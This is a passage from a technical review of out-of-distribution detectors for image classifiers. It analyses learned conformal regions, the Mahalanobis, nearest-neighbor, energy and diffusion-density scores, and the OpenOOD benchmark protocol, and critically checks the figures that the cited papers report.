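1. Draw positives and negatives for each anchor (20 of each in the main image experiments) and compute their distances from it under the current shape.
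2. Set the threshold at the conformal quantile of the positive distances, so that the set holds about 95% of the training positives.
3. Measure how many negatives fall outside, or how large the set is, depending on the objective.
4. Change the shape by a small gradient step that treats the threshold as a constant, then return to step 2.
5. Keep the version of the shape that excluded the most training negatives.
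6. Freeze it and compute a new threshold from held-out calibration pairs. The coverage guarantee comes from this last step.

Gradient-based optimization can't use the count of excluded negatives directly, because a tiny change in the region's shape usually leaves the count the same. Alkhatib and Tay replace the count with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−T(c − t))), where c is the negative's distance and t is the boundary's. With T = 7, a negative counts as 0.97 if it is 0.5 beyond the boundary and as 0.03 if it is 0.5 inside. In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Training with Provably Controllable Learning Bounds*, Jia, Shi and colleagues describe the sigmoid and the Gaussian error function as the two usual substitutes in conformal training.

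There are three training objectives. Exclusion training maximizes the average sigmoid value over the negatives. Volume training, meant for designers who have no negatives, minimizes the logarithm of the set's volume. The combined objective is (1 − λ) times the exclusion term minus λ times the log-volume.

A designer can also adjust the network itself by adding InfoNCE, a standard contrastive loss:

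−log [exp(sim(Z, Z_pos)/τ) / (exp(sim(Z, Z_pos)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(Z, Z_neg)/τ))].

Here sim measures the similarity of two embeddings, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the positive becomes more similar to the anchor than the negatives are. Alkhatib and Tay alternate between updating the shape and updating the weights of the network's penultimate layer.

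Choosing the version with the highest exclusion rate in step 5 requires negatives, so the experiments don't show how well volume training works without them.

### What happens when the threshold is a constant

Treating the threshold as a constant in step 4 has a surprising effect on volume training. For the single-norm set,

log-volume = d log t + log(volume of the unit ball for exponent p) − log det M.

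The embeddings enter this formula only through t. If t is constant, the gradient does not depend on the embeddings. Following the gradient enlarges M, which increases every distance, and the next threshold reset cancels the overall change of scale, leaving only a drift toward equal stretching in all directions and a smaller exponent. In the generalized set, t also affects the gradient for the exponents, but all dimensions share the same t, so dimensions that start with equal scales and exponents stay equal.

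Braun and colleagues avoid this by including the threshold in the loss. Enlarging M then raises one term by exactly as much as it lowers another, so only a change of shape can reduce the loss. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) includes an approximate threshold in its training loss, so rescaling likewise leaves the calibrated width unchanged.

Exclusion training uses the embeddings, but once the threshold is fixed, its gradient depends only on how the negatives vary, not the positives. Suppose there are two coordinates, p = 2, and M can only rescale each coordinate. The positive that sets the threshold differs from its anchor by 2 in the first coordinate and 0.5 in the second, while a negative differs by 3 and 2. The second coordinate separates them better, because the negative's difference is four times as large there and only 1.5 times as large in the first. But stretching the first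 coordinate increases the negative's distance faster, so the gradient gives that coordinate more weight. A gradient step that increases the negative's distance by 1% increases the positive's by about 1.2%, so after the threshold is reset, the negative is closer to the boundary in relative terms. If the gradient included the change in the threshold, it would give more weight to the second coordinate.

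*Conformal Risk Minimization with Variance Reduction* (2024) writes out this full gradient for a general conformal loss. It also cautions that the obvious way to estimate the threshold's contribution from a sample needs a lot of data. The threshold itself is also uncertain when it comes from a small batch. For label sets, *Direct Prediction Set Minimization via Bilevel Conformal Classifier Training* (2025) proves that with batches of s examples, the resulting learning error shrinks at least about as fast as 1/√s and at best in proportion to 1/s.

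Alkhatib and Tay fix the threshold because, they say, sorting isn't differentiable. This isn't a serious obstacle, because the quantile is one of the distances, and an optimizer can differentiate that distance. Braun and colleagues train by differentiating the quantile in this way.

### Coverage and exclusion

Alkhatib and Tay tested the sets on simulated points and three photograph collections. The CIFAR-100 network learned from labels, while the STL10 network learned without them, by contrasting altered copies of photographs. The exclusion rates given earlier for the ball and the ellipsoid come from the revised version of the paper, in which the best learned set excluded 82.5% of negatives on CIFAR-100, nearly twice the ball's share. But on STL10, the ellipsoid beat most of the learned sets.

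The STL10 result suggests that training often produces a shape much worse than the best one. Every ellipsoid is also a single-norm set with p = 2, so a perfect optimizer would always find a single-norm set that excludes at least as many training negatives as the ellipsoid. Starting training from the ellipsoid's matrix would be a sensible precaution.

The learned sets' coverage was close to the target. On CIFAR-100, two sets trained for exclusion contained 95.1% and 95.0% of new positives. Alkhatib and Tay contrast this with two versions of hedged instance embedding, which represents each image by a probability distribution instead of a point. The regions from those two versions contained 69.1% and 78.9% of new positives. As with the convex hull, the difference mostly shows the value of calibration, which a designer could apply to the hedged embedding regions too.

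An earlier version of the paper gives quite different figures, so results are best compared within one version. For example, the ball's exclusion rate on CIFAR-100 was 67.8% instead of 43.1%, and the ellipsoid's on ImageNet100 was 7.1% instead of 76.3%. The earlier figures below are exclusion rates, with the natural logarithm of the volume in parentheses, without the sets trained with the contrastive loss.

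| Set | Simulation | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | 18.8% (7.36) | 67.8% (519) | 15.1% (822) |
| Ellipsoid | 32.4% (6.51) | 10.8% (−2,233) | 7.1% (619) |
| Single norm, volume | 42.9% (6.25) | 56.8% (−1,127) | 27.7% (1,061) |
| Generalized, volume | 23.1% (−58.64) | 66.5% (−430) | 36.3% (467) |
| Single norm, exclusion | 45.8% (10.75) | 77.6% (3,044) | 69.7% (1,962) |
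| Generalized, exclusion | 39.6% (4.28) | 74.8% (149) | 51.6% (1,090) |
| Single norm, combined | 49.0% (6.69) | 57.6% (−1,100) | 31.0% (1,072) |
| Generalized, combined | 34.8% (−99.21) | 66.4% (−423) | 37.4% (490) |

On both photograph collections, the sets trained for exclusion did best. The combined objective gave almost the same results as volume alone, probably because the exclusion term can't exceed 1 while the log-volume can reach the thousands.

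Training for volume didn't reliably produce small sets. On ImageNet100, the single-norm set trained for volume was larger than both the ball and the ellipsoid, and on CIFAR-100 it was much larger than the ellipsoid, even though the single-norm family includes both shapes. The revised version also reports that increasing the weight on volume didn't consistently shrink the set. One would expect these results if the volume gradient doesn't depend on the data. In the simulation, however, the single-norm set trained for volume ended up slightly smaller than the ellipsoid. A lucky starting shape, the choice of version in step 5, or a difference between the code and its description could explain that.

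Every set covered 94.8% to 95.0% of positives in the simulation and on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet100 the four sets trained with a volume term covered only 92.5% to 93.2%. Recalibration should have prevented this shortfall whatever the set's shape, and the paper doesn't explain it. The shortfall also makes those sets' exclusion rates look a little better than they would at the target coverage.

Adding the contrastive loss to exclusion training raised the exclusion rate on ImageNet100 from 51.6% to 72.4% for the generalized set and from 69.7% to 74.1% for the single-norm set. On CIFAR-100, neither rate changed by more than 1.4 points. Volumes before and after this step aren't comparable because the embeddings change. For example, halving every 512-dimensional embedding would lower the log-volume by 355 without changing which images the set excludes.

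### Whether smaller sets exclude more

Volume training relies on the claim that smaller sets exclude more negatives. Alkhatib and Tay prove this only for nested sets, such as all those with the same M and p, and calibration already chooses the smallest of these with the required coverage. Training chooses M and p themselves, and when two sets differ in either value, each usually contains points that the other leaves out. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the comparisons that volume training makes. Alkhatib and Tay described the link between volume and exclusion as theoretically established in the earlier version of their abstract, but in the August 2026 conference version they say only that they "theoretically motivate" it.

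In the earlier CIFAR-100 results, larger sets excluded more, and a designer who picked the smallest set would have chosen the worst one. The rank correlation between volume and exclusion across the eight sets in the table is 0.95, but it should be negative if the claim holds. On ImageNet100 it is 0.43. This is partly because exclusion training lets a set grow in directions where there are no negatives.

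The revised simulation appears to be another counterexample, since the smallest set excluded 52.6% of negatives and the larger ellipsoid excluded 61.8%. The simulation has five equally large classes of points in three dimensions: two stretched normal clouds and three crescents. However, the smallest set's reported volume works out to about four millionths of a cubic unit, which can't be right. Every crescent includes normal noise with standard deviation 1, so its density is never above 0.064 per cubic unit. A set that small would hold practically no points from the three crescents, so its coverage could be at most about 40%, but the reported coverage is 94.7%. The average log-volumes of −58.64 and −99.21 in the earlier simulation are impossible for the same reason.

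Alkhatib and Tay also ran a more controlled test on simulated data. They varied only the exponent p, first holding the coverage fixed and then the volume:

| p | Exclusion at 95% coverage | Log-volume at 95% coverage | Exclusion at log-volume 7.30 | Coverage at log-volume 7.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 14.5% | 7.30 | 14.5% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 7.04 | 11.9% | 96.2% |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 7.02 | 12.6% | 96.3% |
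| 0.5 | 20.3% | 7.09 | 15.1% | 96.0% |

At fixed coverage, lowering p from 2 to 1 made the set smaller and excluded more negatives, which fits the claim. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.5 made the set about 7% larger but still increased exclusion. At fixed volume, the share of negatives excluded varied from 11.9% to 15.1%, so volume doesn't determine exclusion even among such similar shapes. On CIFAR-100, Alkhatib and Tay found that lower exponents excluded fewer negatives at fixed coverage, and concluded that the best shape depends on the local geometry of the embeddings.

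The shared threshold and the position of the anchors partly explain the low exclusion rates in this test. The ball's radius is 7.07, while the class centers lie roughly on a circle of radius 4, with neighboring centers about 4.7 apart. A ball wide enough to reach across an anchor's own class also reaches well into the neighboring classes.

Alkhatib and Tay acknowledge that volume and exclusion are only weakly linked in high dimensions, and that estimating the exclusion rate faithfully probably requires more negatives as the dimension grows. The need for more negatives is a bigger problem for learning a shape than for measuring its performance. For a fixed set, 5,000 independent negatives give an estimate of the exclusion rate with a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points in any number of dimensions. A flexible shape, however, may fit the particular negatives used in training and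 do worse on new ones. In Alkhatib and Tay's sensitivity tests, changing the number of positives and negatives per anchor had little effect on exclusion.

### From altered copies to other images of the same class

Coverage of altered copies doesn't guarantee the same coverage of other photographs in the anchor's class. Alkhatib and Tay measured both on CIFAR-100, using sets calibrated on altered copies:

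| Set | Coverage of altered copies | Coverage of same-class images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ball | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| Ellipsoid | 95.1% | 91.5% |
| Single norm, exclusion | 94.8% | 94.9% |
| Generalized, exclusion | 95.1% | 88.4% |
| Single norm, volume | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| Generalized, volume | 95.0% | 97.5% |

The ball contained more of the same-class images than of the altered copies, probably because training the network on labels brings images of a class close together, while altering an image can move the copy away from its original. The generalized set trained for exclusion left out 11.6% of same-class images, more than twice the intended share.

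Alkhatib and Tay consider these differences generally small, and they offer a theoretical bound on how far coverage can fall. If the set holds a share 1 − α of the generated positives, they state that it holds at least

1 − α/P(the positive has the anchor's label)

of images drawn from the anchor's class. If alterations never change the label, the probability in the denominator is 1 and the bound guarantees 95%. The measured 88.4% contradicts this. The proof actually bounds the coverage of those altered copies that keep the anchor's label, which says nothing about separate photographs of the same class. To guarantee coverage of the class, a designer would have to calibrate on pairs of different photographs with the same label.

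## Softmax, distance and density detectors

Alkhatib and Tay compared their learned sets with eight other OOD detectors. Each of the eight uses a hand-chosen score, whose formula determines the shape of the region. In the formulas below, z is an input's embedding, d is the number of dimensions, l₁, …, l_C are the logits for C classes, and a higher score again means a stranger input.

### Top softmax probability and energy

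Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector uses the top softmax probability:

s(x) = −maxᵢ [exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)].

Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed the energy score in 2020:

s(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ).

The largest logit dominates the sum, so the energy is close to minus the largest logit and at most log C below it. Both scores need only the logits of an ordinary trained classifier.

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks gives three photographs these logits:

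| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Truck | Top probability | Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 98.7% | −5.01 |
| B | 10 | 9 | 8 | 66.5% | −10.41 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 66.5% | −3.41 |

Top probability ranks B as stranger than A, while energy ranks them the other way round. B contains strong evidence for several classes, as a picture of a cat and a dog together might, so it is ambiguous but not necessarily unfamiliar. C's logits are B's minus 7, which divides every exponential by the same number and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Softmax therefore can't distinguish strong evidence for several classes from weak evidence for all of them, but energy can.

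But the usual training loss also depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which may mean little in some networks. Müller and Hein (2025) tested detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five OOD collections in *Mahalanobis++*. The average FPR95 across the classifiers was 52.7% for the top probability and 53.0% for energy. Energy was much better on one large vision transformer (29.4% against 40.2%) and much worse on a ResNet-50 (95.9% against 72.0%).

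With the top-probability score, the acceptance region is a union of convex regions, one for each class. An embedding is in class i's region if Σ exp(lⱼ − lᵢ), summed over the other classes, is small enough. The energy detector flags a convex region where all the logits are low and accepts everything outside it. Both acceptance regions extend to infinity.

They also extend along directions that the classifier ignores. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that a ResNet-50 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from an embedding of 2,048 numbers. The embedding can therefore move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any logit, and no logit-based score can detect a difference that lies entirely in those directions. Zöngür and colleagues found that the directions with little or no effect on the logits were especially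 useful for detecting far-OOD images. Their detector compares an image's embedding with training embeddings in those directions, then combines the result with an energy score computed from the remaining directions.

Other successors to the energy score prune or rescale the embedding before computing the logits. In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) found that two of these methods, ASH and SCALE, led their main comparison on a ResNet-50 but did badly on transformers. On a Swin-B transformer, the average AUROC was 63.6% for SCALE and 23.2% for ASH.

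### Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis detector in 2018. It estimates a mean μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ for the variation within classes, then computes

s(x) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The acceptance region is a union of ellipsoids with the same size, shape and orientation, one around each class mean. Fitting them requires class labels and one pass over the training data, but no further training of the network. The detector stores C means and one matrix. Multiplying the means by Σ^(−1/2) before storing them, and each input's embedding once, reduces the work per input to about d² + Cd operations, or about 313,000 with 512 dimensions and 100 classes.

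The Mahalanobis score assumes that embeddings are normally distributed within each class, with the same covariance in every class. Müller and Hein found large departures from both assumptions. In high dimensions, normally distributed embeddings of one class should all have nearly the same length, but in a SwinV2 transformer the lengths varied greatly within and between classes. The score rose with length for both familiar and unfamiliar images.

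Expanding the formula shows why short embeddings are a problem. Write the embedding as z = ru, where r is its length and u its direction. Its squared distance from class c is

r² uᵀΣ⁻¹u − 2r uᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

As r approaches zero, only the last term remains. If that term is below the threshold for even one class, the detector accepts every sufficiently short embedding, whatever its direction. Plain black or single-color images often produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings. Detection improved when Müller and Hein artificially lengthened OOD embeddings and worsened when they shortened them.

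### Mahalanobis++: removing the length

Mahalanobis++ replaces every embedding z with z/‖z‖₂ before estimating the means and the covariance, and normalizes each test embedding in the same way. The detector therefore accepts every positive multiple of any embedding it accepts, so its acceptance region in the original space is a set of cones from the origin.

Normalization reduced the average FPR95 over the 44 classifiers from 42.5% to 34.9%. On the SwinV2 transformer, with NINCO as the OOD data, FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic images such as noise, counting a test as failed if FPR95 was at least 10%. On three networks, the original detector failed 5, 10 and 14 of these tests, while Mahalanobis++ passed them all.

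With normalization, the covariance matrix also fitted the classes more evenly. At 95% coverage on the SwinV2 network, the original detector flagged ID images from 634 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The normalized detector flagged ID images from 728, so its false alarms were somewhat less concentrated.

Removing an embedding's length also removes any information the length contained. FPR95 rose by 2 to 3 points on three of the 44 networks. Two of the three were vision transformers trained with a particular combination of image alterations and regularization, and their embedding lengths already behaved much as the normal model predicts.

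### MahaVar: using the distances to all classes

The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class. Kim and Yoon noticed that familiar images tend to be close to one class and far from all the others, while the distances for OOD images are more even. Their detector, MahaVar, starts from normalized embeddings and subtracts a multiple of the variance of the squared distances D_c to the class means:

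s(x) = min_c D_c − α Var_c(D_c).

Suppose two inputs have squared distances of (10, 30, 30, 30) and (10, 14, 14, 14) from four classes. Both have a squared distance of 10 from their nearest class, so the original score can't separate them. The variances of the squared distances are 75 and 3. With α = 0.05, subtracting α times the variance from the original score gives 6.25 and 9.85, so the second input ranks as more out-of-distribution.

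The explanation draws on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. Embeddings of each class gather near their mean, and the means spread out until they are equally far apart. An embedding near one mean is then about equally far from all the others, so its variance is high. An OOD embedding may be just as close to its nearest class, but if part of it points outside the space spanned by the class means, its variance tends to be lower.

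These are Kim and Yoon's results under the OpenOOD v1.5 protocol, with the ImageNet figures averaged over a ResNet-50 and two transformers:

| ID data | Measure | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | AUROC | 80.2% | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet | FPR95 | 62.9% | 47.4% | 44.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 66.9% | 82.8% | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 90.7% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
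| CIFAR-10 | AUROC | 88.1% | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 66.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |

Most of the improvement over the 2018 detector comes from normalization. MahaVar had the highest average AUROC in the main comparison on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but a nearest-neighbor detector scored slightly higher on CIFAR-10, at 91.8%.

The variance is useful only as a correction. On its own, it had an AUROC of 59.9% on ImageNet. It also helps less when the embedding has too few dimensions for the class means to be equally spaced. A thousand equally spaced means need at least 999 dimensions, but the embedding of ViT-B, one of the transformers, has only 768. The variance term added 0.3 points of AUROC on ViT-B and 1.2 on each of the other two networks.

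Choosing α requires some OOD data. Kim and Yoon tuned it on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also included in the ImageNet test average. On the ResNet-50, raising α from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A ratio-based version with no α to tune did about as well as MahaVar on that network.

With the variance term, the region is also no longer a union of ellipsoids. Without normalization, both terms of the score grow with the square of an embedding's distance from the center. If α is large enough, the variance term grows faster in some directions, and the detector accepts embeddings arbitrarily far away. Normalization prevents this by putting every embedding on a sphere of radius 1.

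### Nearest neighbors

The detector of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. It stores the normalized embeddings of the training images and computes

s(x) = r_k(z), the distance from z to its k-th nearest stored embedding.

A point is inside the acceptance region if at least k stored embeddings lie within distance t of it. With k = 1, the region is the union of balls of radius t around the stored embeddings. The method needs no labels beyond any used to train the network.

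Thresholding this distance is equivalent to thresholding a rough density estimate. If k of n stored embeddings lie within distance r_k of z, the density near z is approximately k/(n c r_k^(d−1)), where c is a constant. The exponent is d − 1 because normalized embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere. Sun and colleagues prove that the test matches an optimal classifier built from this estimate if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the areas where ID data are sparse. Much the same assumption justifies minimum-volume regions.

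Normalization matters here too, since FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points worse without it. In that network, ID images tended to have longer embeddings than OOD images, so two ID embeddings could be far apart even if they pointed in similar directions.

In 2022, the nearest-neighbor detector had an FPR95 of 54.7% on an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 87.4% for Mahalanobis distance. That ranking reversed in Müller and Hein's later comparison, where Mahalanobis++ had a lower FPR95 than nearest neighbors on all 44 networks, averaging 34.9% against 48.9%. Normalization accounts for some of the reversal. On a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, normalization alone reduced the Mahalanobis FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%, just below the nearest-neighbor figure of 47.0%.

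The main weakness of nearest-neighbor detectors is that a near-OOD image can pass because it resembles a few unusual training images. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that extreme training embeddings were on average closer to near-OOD images than to ordinary ID images. They clipped each coordinate's extreme values to a fixed percentile, which reduced the nearest-neighbor FPR95 by 5.7 points on iNaturalist. A single radius also makes false alarms more likely for widely scattered classes, because their members have more distant neighbors.

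A nearest-neighbor detector that keeps every ImageNet training embedding stores over two billion numbers, because there are more than a million images with 2,048 numbers each. Sun and colleagues got nearly the same FPR95 as with the full set, 54.3%, using a random 1% of the images and a correspondingly smaller k. Processing an image then took 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for the softmax detector, compared with 10.3 for the full search and 35.8 for Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was probably slowest because of how it was implemented. Repeating the d² multiplication for each of 1,000 classes takes more computation than the full search, but transforming the embedding once takes far less.

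### CIDER: training the embeddings for distance

CIDER, which Yifei Ming and colleagues published in 2023, changes the network instead of the score. During training, each class has a learned prototype p_c, a point on the unit sphere. For an image of class y, the main term of the loss is

−log [exp(p_yᵀz/τ) / Σ_c exp(p_cᵀz/τ)],

where τ has the same role as in InfoNCE. This pulls the image toward its own prototype, and a second term pushes the prototypes apart. The detector then uses the nearest-neighbor distance as before. If training succeeds, the acceptance region is a set of compact patches on the sphere, one per class.

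CIDER needs labels and a full training run, so it can't be added to an existing network. Its single prototype per class may also represent a varied class poorly. PALM, a successor, uses several per class, but Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that using the same number for every class causes other problems. With six prototypes for each CIFAR-100 class, about 9% nearly coincided with a prototype of another class. For example, a leopard prototype nearly coincided with a tiger prototype. Their method, APEX, chooses a number for each class before training and then scores inputs with an adjusted Mahalanobis distance.

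### Detectors that combine scores

ViM (virtual-logit matching), which Haoqi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines energy with a distance. It finds the directions in which the training embeddings vary most and measures the part of a new embedding outside them, z⊥. It then treats the length of that part as the logit of an imaginary extra class:

s(x) = exp(a‖z⊥‖) / [exp(a‖z⊥‖) + Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)],

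where a is a scale fitted on the training data. This ranks inputs in the same order as a‖z⊥‖ − log Σⱼ exp(lⱼ), the scaled length plus the energy. The acceptance region is a tube around the main directions of variation, and it widens where the logits are high. ViM misses OOD inputs that stay close to those directions and have a high logit for some class. In Müller and Hein's comparison its average FPR95 was 41.9%, slightly better than plain Mahalanobis distance and seven points worse than Mahalanobis++.

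COMBOOD, by Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026), in *COMBOOD*, adds a nearest-neighbor score to a Mahalanobis score. Apart from a constant,

s(x) = √d log r_k + D²/2.

One part, the nearest-neighbor distance r_k, is computed from the normalized final embedding. The other, the Mahalanobis distance D, is computed from the highest and lowest values entering each activation layer, which retain some of the information about size that normalization removes. D uses one overall mean instead of class means, and a constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix stabilizes it.

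Rajasekaran and colleagues chose plain addition to avoid arbitrary weights, but the factor √d is itself a fixed weight and doesn't always suit the data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, adding the Mahalanobis part raised the nearest-neighbor detector's average far-OOD AUROC from 82.4% to 85.9% but lowered its near-OOD AUROC from 80.2% to 78.8%.

The last of Alkhatib and Tay's eight rivals is D-KNN, a 2026 method that, judging by its name, belongs to the nearest-neighbor family.

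### Why a likelihood can favor unfamiliar images

A density detector scores an image x by s(x) = −log p(x), where p is the density estimated by a generative model trained on ID images. It needs no labels, and its acceptance region is a level set of p, which would be the minimum-volume region if the estimate were exact.

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, so a detector based on likelihood ranked the two datasets in the wrong order. They traced much of the effect to the pixel values of the house numbers, which have a similar average to those in CIFAR-10 but vary less.

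A biased coin shows how a foreign input can be so likely. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails. But there are about 17 trillion sequences with ten tails, so about 13% of runs have exactly ten tails, while only about one in 38,000 is all heads. A run of 100 heads is therefore suspicious, but a detector that flags low likelihoods would never flag it.

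The *typical set* contains the outcomes that together make up nearly all of the probability, and it may not include the most likely outcome. In the earlier example of a 512-dimensional normal distribution, the density is highest at the center, but nearly all samples lie about 22.6 away from it. Suppose outliers have the same center and a standard deviation of 0.8. They lie about 18.1 from the center, where the ID density is higher than at almost any ID example, so a detector that accepts the densest 95% of ID examples misses nearly all the outliers.

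A typicality test instead flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually low *or* unusually high:

s(x) = |−log p(x) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over ID inputs. In the normal example, the acceptance region becomes a shell with a hollow center, and the test catches practically all the outliers. It still reduces each input to one number, so a foreign image with an ordinary likelihood passes.

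Typicality is only part of the explanation, because a density also depends on how the data are measured. Suppose images have brightness x between 0 and 1, with density 2x, so the brightest images have the highest density. If a designer records x³ instead, the density of the new measurement is 2/(3x), which is highest for the darkest images. The ranking reverses even though the images are the same. The volume of a covering set depends on the choice of measurement in the same way. A generative model can also be wrong about areas where it had no training data.

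More recent pixel-based detectors often use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and don't rely on likelihood alone. One called LMD hides parts of an image in a checkerboard pattern, fills them in with the model, and measures how much the result differs from the original. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its AUROC was 99.2% on images of house numbers but only 60.7% on CIFAR-100, probably because the model can also reconstruct photographs of similar objects.

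### Density models fitted to embeddings

*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) applies density modelling to embeddings instead of pixels. For each of three pretrained image networks (CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50), Bhuyan trained one diffusion model on the raw embeddings and another on embeddings with every coordinate rescaled to the same mean and variance.

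A diffusion model can calculate a density because it defines a smooth flow f that carries an embedding z to a point z_T in a simple normal distribution. The density at that point is known, so the calculation only has to correct for how much the flow expands or compresses the space along the way:

log p(z) = log p_T(z_T) + ∫₀ᵀ ∇·f(z_t, t) dt.

Bhuyan uses held-out ID images to convert each log-likelihood into a p-value. For each network, the detector takes the smaller of the two p-values and recalibrates it. It then flags an image if the smallest of the three recalibrated values is below a threshold set on ID data. The acceptance region therefore contains only images whose recalibrated values are at or above the threshold for all three networks.

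With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the combined detector's AUROC was 95.1% on house numbers, 94.2% on CIFAR-100 and 96.3% on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. One network's density model did better alone on each dataset, but the best network was different each time, so combining the models protects against choosing the wrong one.

Bhuyan proves that the combination catches at least as many OOD images as the best single network, but only when both use the same p-value threshold. At that threshold, the combination would also raise more false alarms. If the three p-values were independent, a threshold of 5% would flag 14.3% of ID images, and the threshold would have to be about 1.7% to bring the false alarm rate back to 5%. At the same false alarm rate, the combination can therefore catch fewer OOD images than the best network.

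The results were less even with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. These are AUROCs:

| Detector | Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Textures | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | ResNet-50 classifier trained on CIFAR-100 | 48.3% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 28.2% |
| Nearest neighbors | DINOv2 | 93.0% | 88.1% | 99.2% | 90.9% |
| Diffusion density | DINOv2 | 92.3% | 64.2% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
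| Combined diffusion densities | All three | 89.2% | 80.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The two DINOv2 rows give the fairest comparison of scores because they use the same network. The diffusion model did better on faces, but the nearest-neighbor distance did much better on house numbers and slightly better on CIFAR-10. The learned density therefore did not clearly improve on the simple distance.

With an AUROC of 28.2% on faces, the Mahalanobis detector usually rated celebrity portraits as *more* familiar than CIFAR-100 images. Its AUROC was 77.2% when CIFAR-10 was the ID data. Bhuyan attributes the drop to 100 classes fragmenting the covariance model, but the standard Mahalanobis detector uses a single covariance matrix for any number of classes. A simpler explanation is that CIFAR-100 includes the classes baby, boy, girl, man and woman, while CIFAR-10 has no people. By Bitterwolf and colleagues'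 rule, many of the portraits wouldn't count as OOD for CIFAR-100. Short embeddings may also have contributed, and repeating the test with Mahalanobis++ would help to settle this.

The perfect scores on faces and textures need similar caution. Bhuyan enlarged the CIFAR photographs from 32 to 224 pixels across, which leaves them blurry. If the faces and textures were not reduced to 32 pixels first, a detector could recognize them by their sharpness alone.

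The diffusion approach also takes much more compute than the others. Its six density models have 285 million parameters in total, and scoring one image requires evaluating each model many times to follow the flow.

In the table below, n is the number of stored embeddings and m is the number of activation-layer values that COMBOOD uses. The computation estimates exclude running the image network.

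| Detector | Acceptance region | Labels needed | Cost per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top softmax probability | One unbounded convex region per class | To train the classifier | C |
| Energy | Everything outside a convex zone of low logits | To train the classifier | C |
| Mahalanobis | Identical ellipsoids around the class means | Yes | d² + Cd |
| Mahalanobis++ | Cones around the class directions | Yes | d² + Cd |
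| MahaVar | Cones, adjusted for distances to the other classes | Yes | d² + Cd |
| Nearest neighbors | Points with at least k stored embeddings nearby | No | nd |
| CIDER | Compact patches on a sphere | Yes, with retraining | nd |
| ViM | A tube that widens where logits are high | To train the classifier | Up to d² |
| COMBOOD | A trade-off between closeness to stored embeddings and to one overall mean | To train the classifier | nd + m² |
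| Pixel likelihood | A density level set, or a shell for typicality | No | At least one pass through a generative model |
| Diffusion density on embeddings | A density level set in embedding space | No | Many passes through each density model |

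## How benchmarks compare detectors

The AUROC and FPR95 figures for rival detectors come from papers that used different networks and datasets, so a better figure doesn't necessarily mean a better detector. A benchmark tries to hold everything except the detector fixed. Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote in *OpenOOD* (2022) that they built one because some papers reported results only on datasets where their method did well, and because even papers with the same datasets prepared the images differently. For version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than 100 recent papers and still found no consistent choice of datasets.

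### A standard comparison

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, a researcher following OpenOOD v1.5 takes these steps:

1. Train a ResNet-18 classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images. Do this three times, to get three networks.
2. Set aside 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images for validation and keep 9,000 for the final test.
3. Collect the OOD test images. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are near-OOD. MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365 (scenes) are far-OOD. Leave out images that overlap with the ID classes, including 1,305 from Places365.
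4. Choose the detector's settings, such as the number of neighbors, by the AUROC between the ID validation images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images. These come from 20 categories that don't appear in the OOD test images.
5. Score the test images and compute the metrics for each OOD dataset. Average them within the near and far groups, then over the three networks.

For ImageNet, the benchmark uses ready-made networks, so each detector gets only one run. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to divide the OOD datasets by content because the ID data cover 1,000 varied classes, so they divided them by how well existing detectors did. In the ImageNet results, "near" therefore mainly means that existing detectors found the dataset hard.

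These are some of their AUROCs. CIDER retrains the network, while the other detectors use an ordinary classifier.

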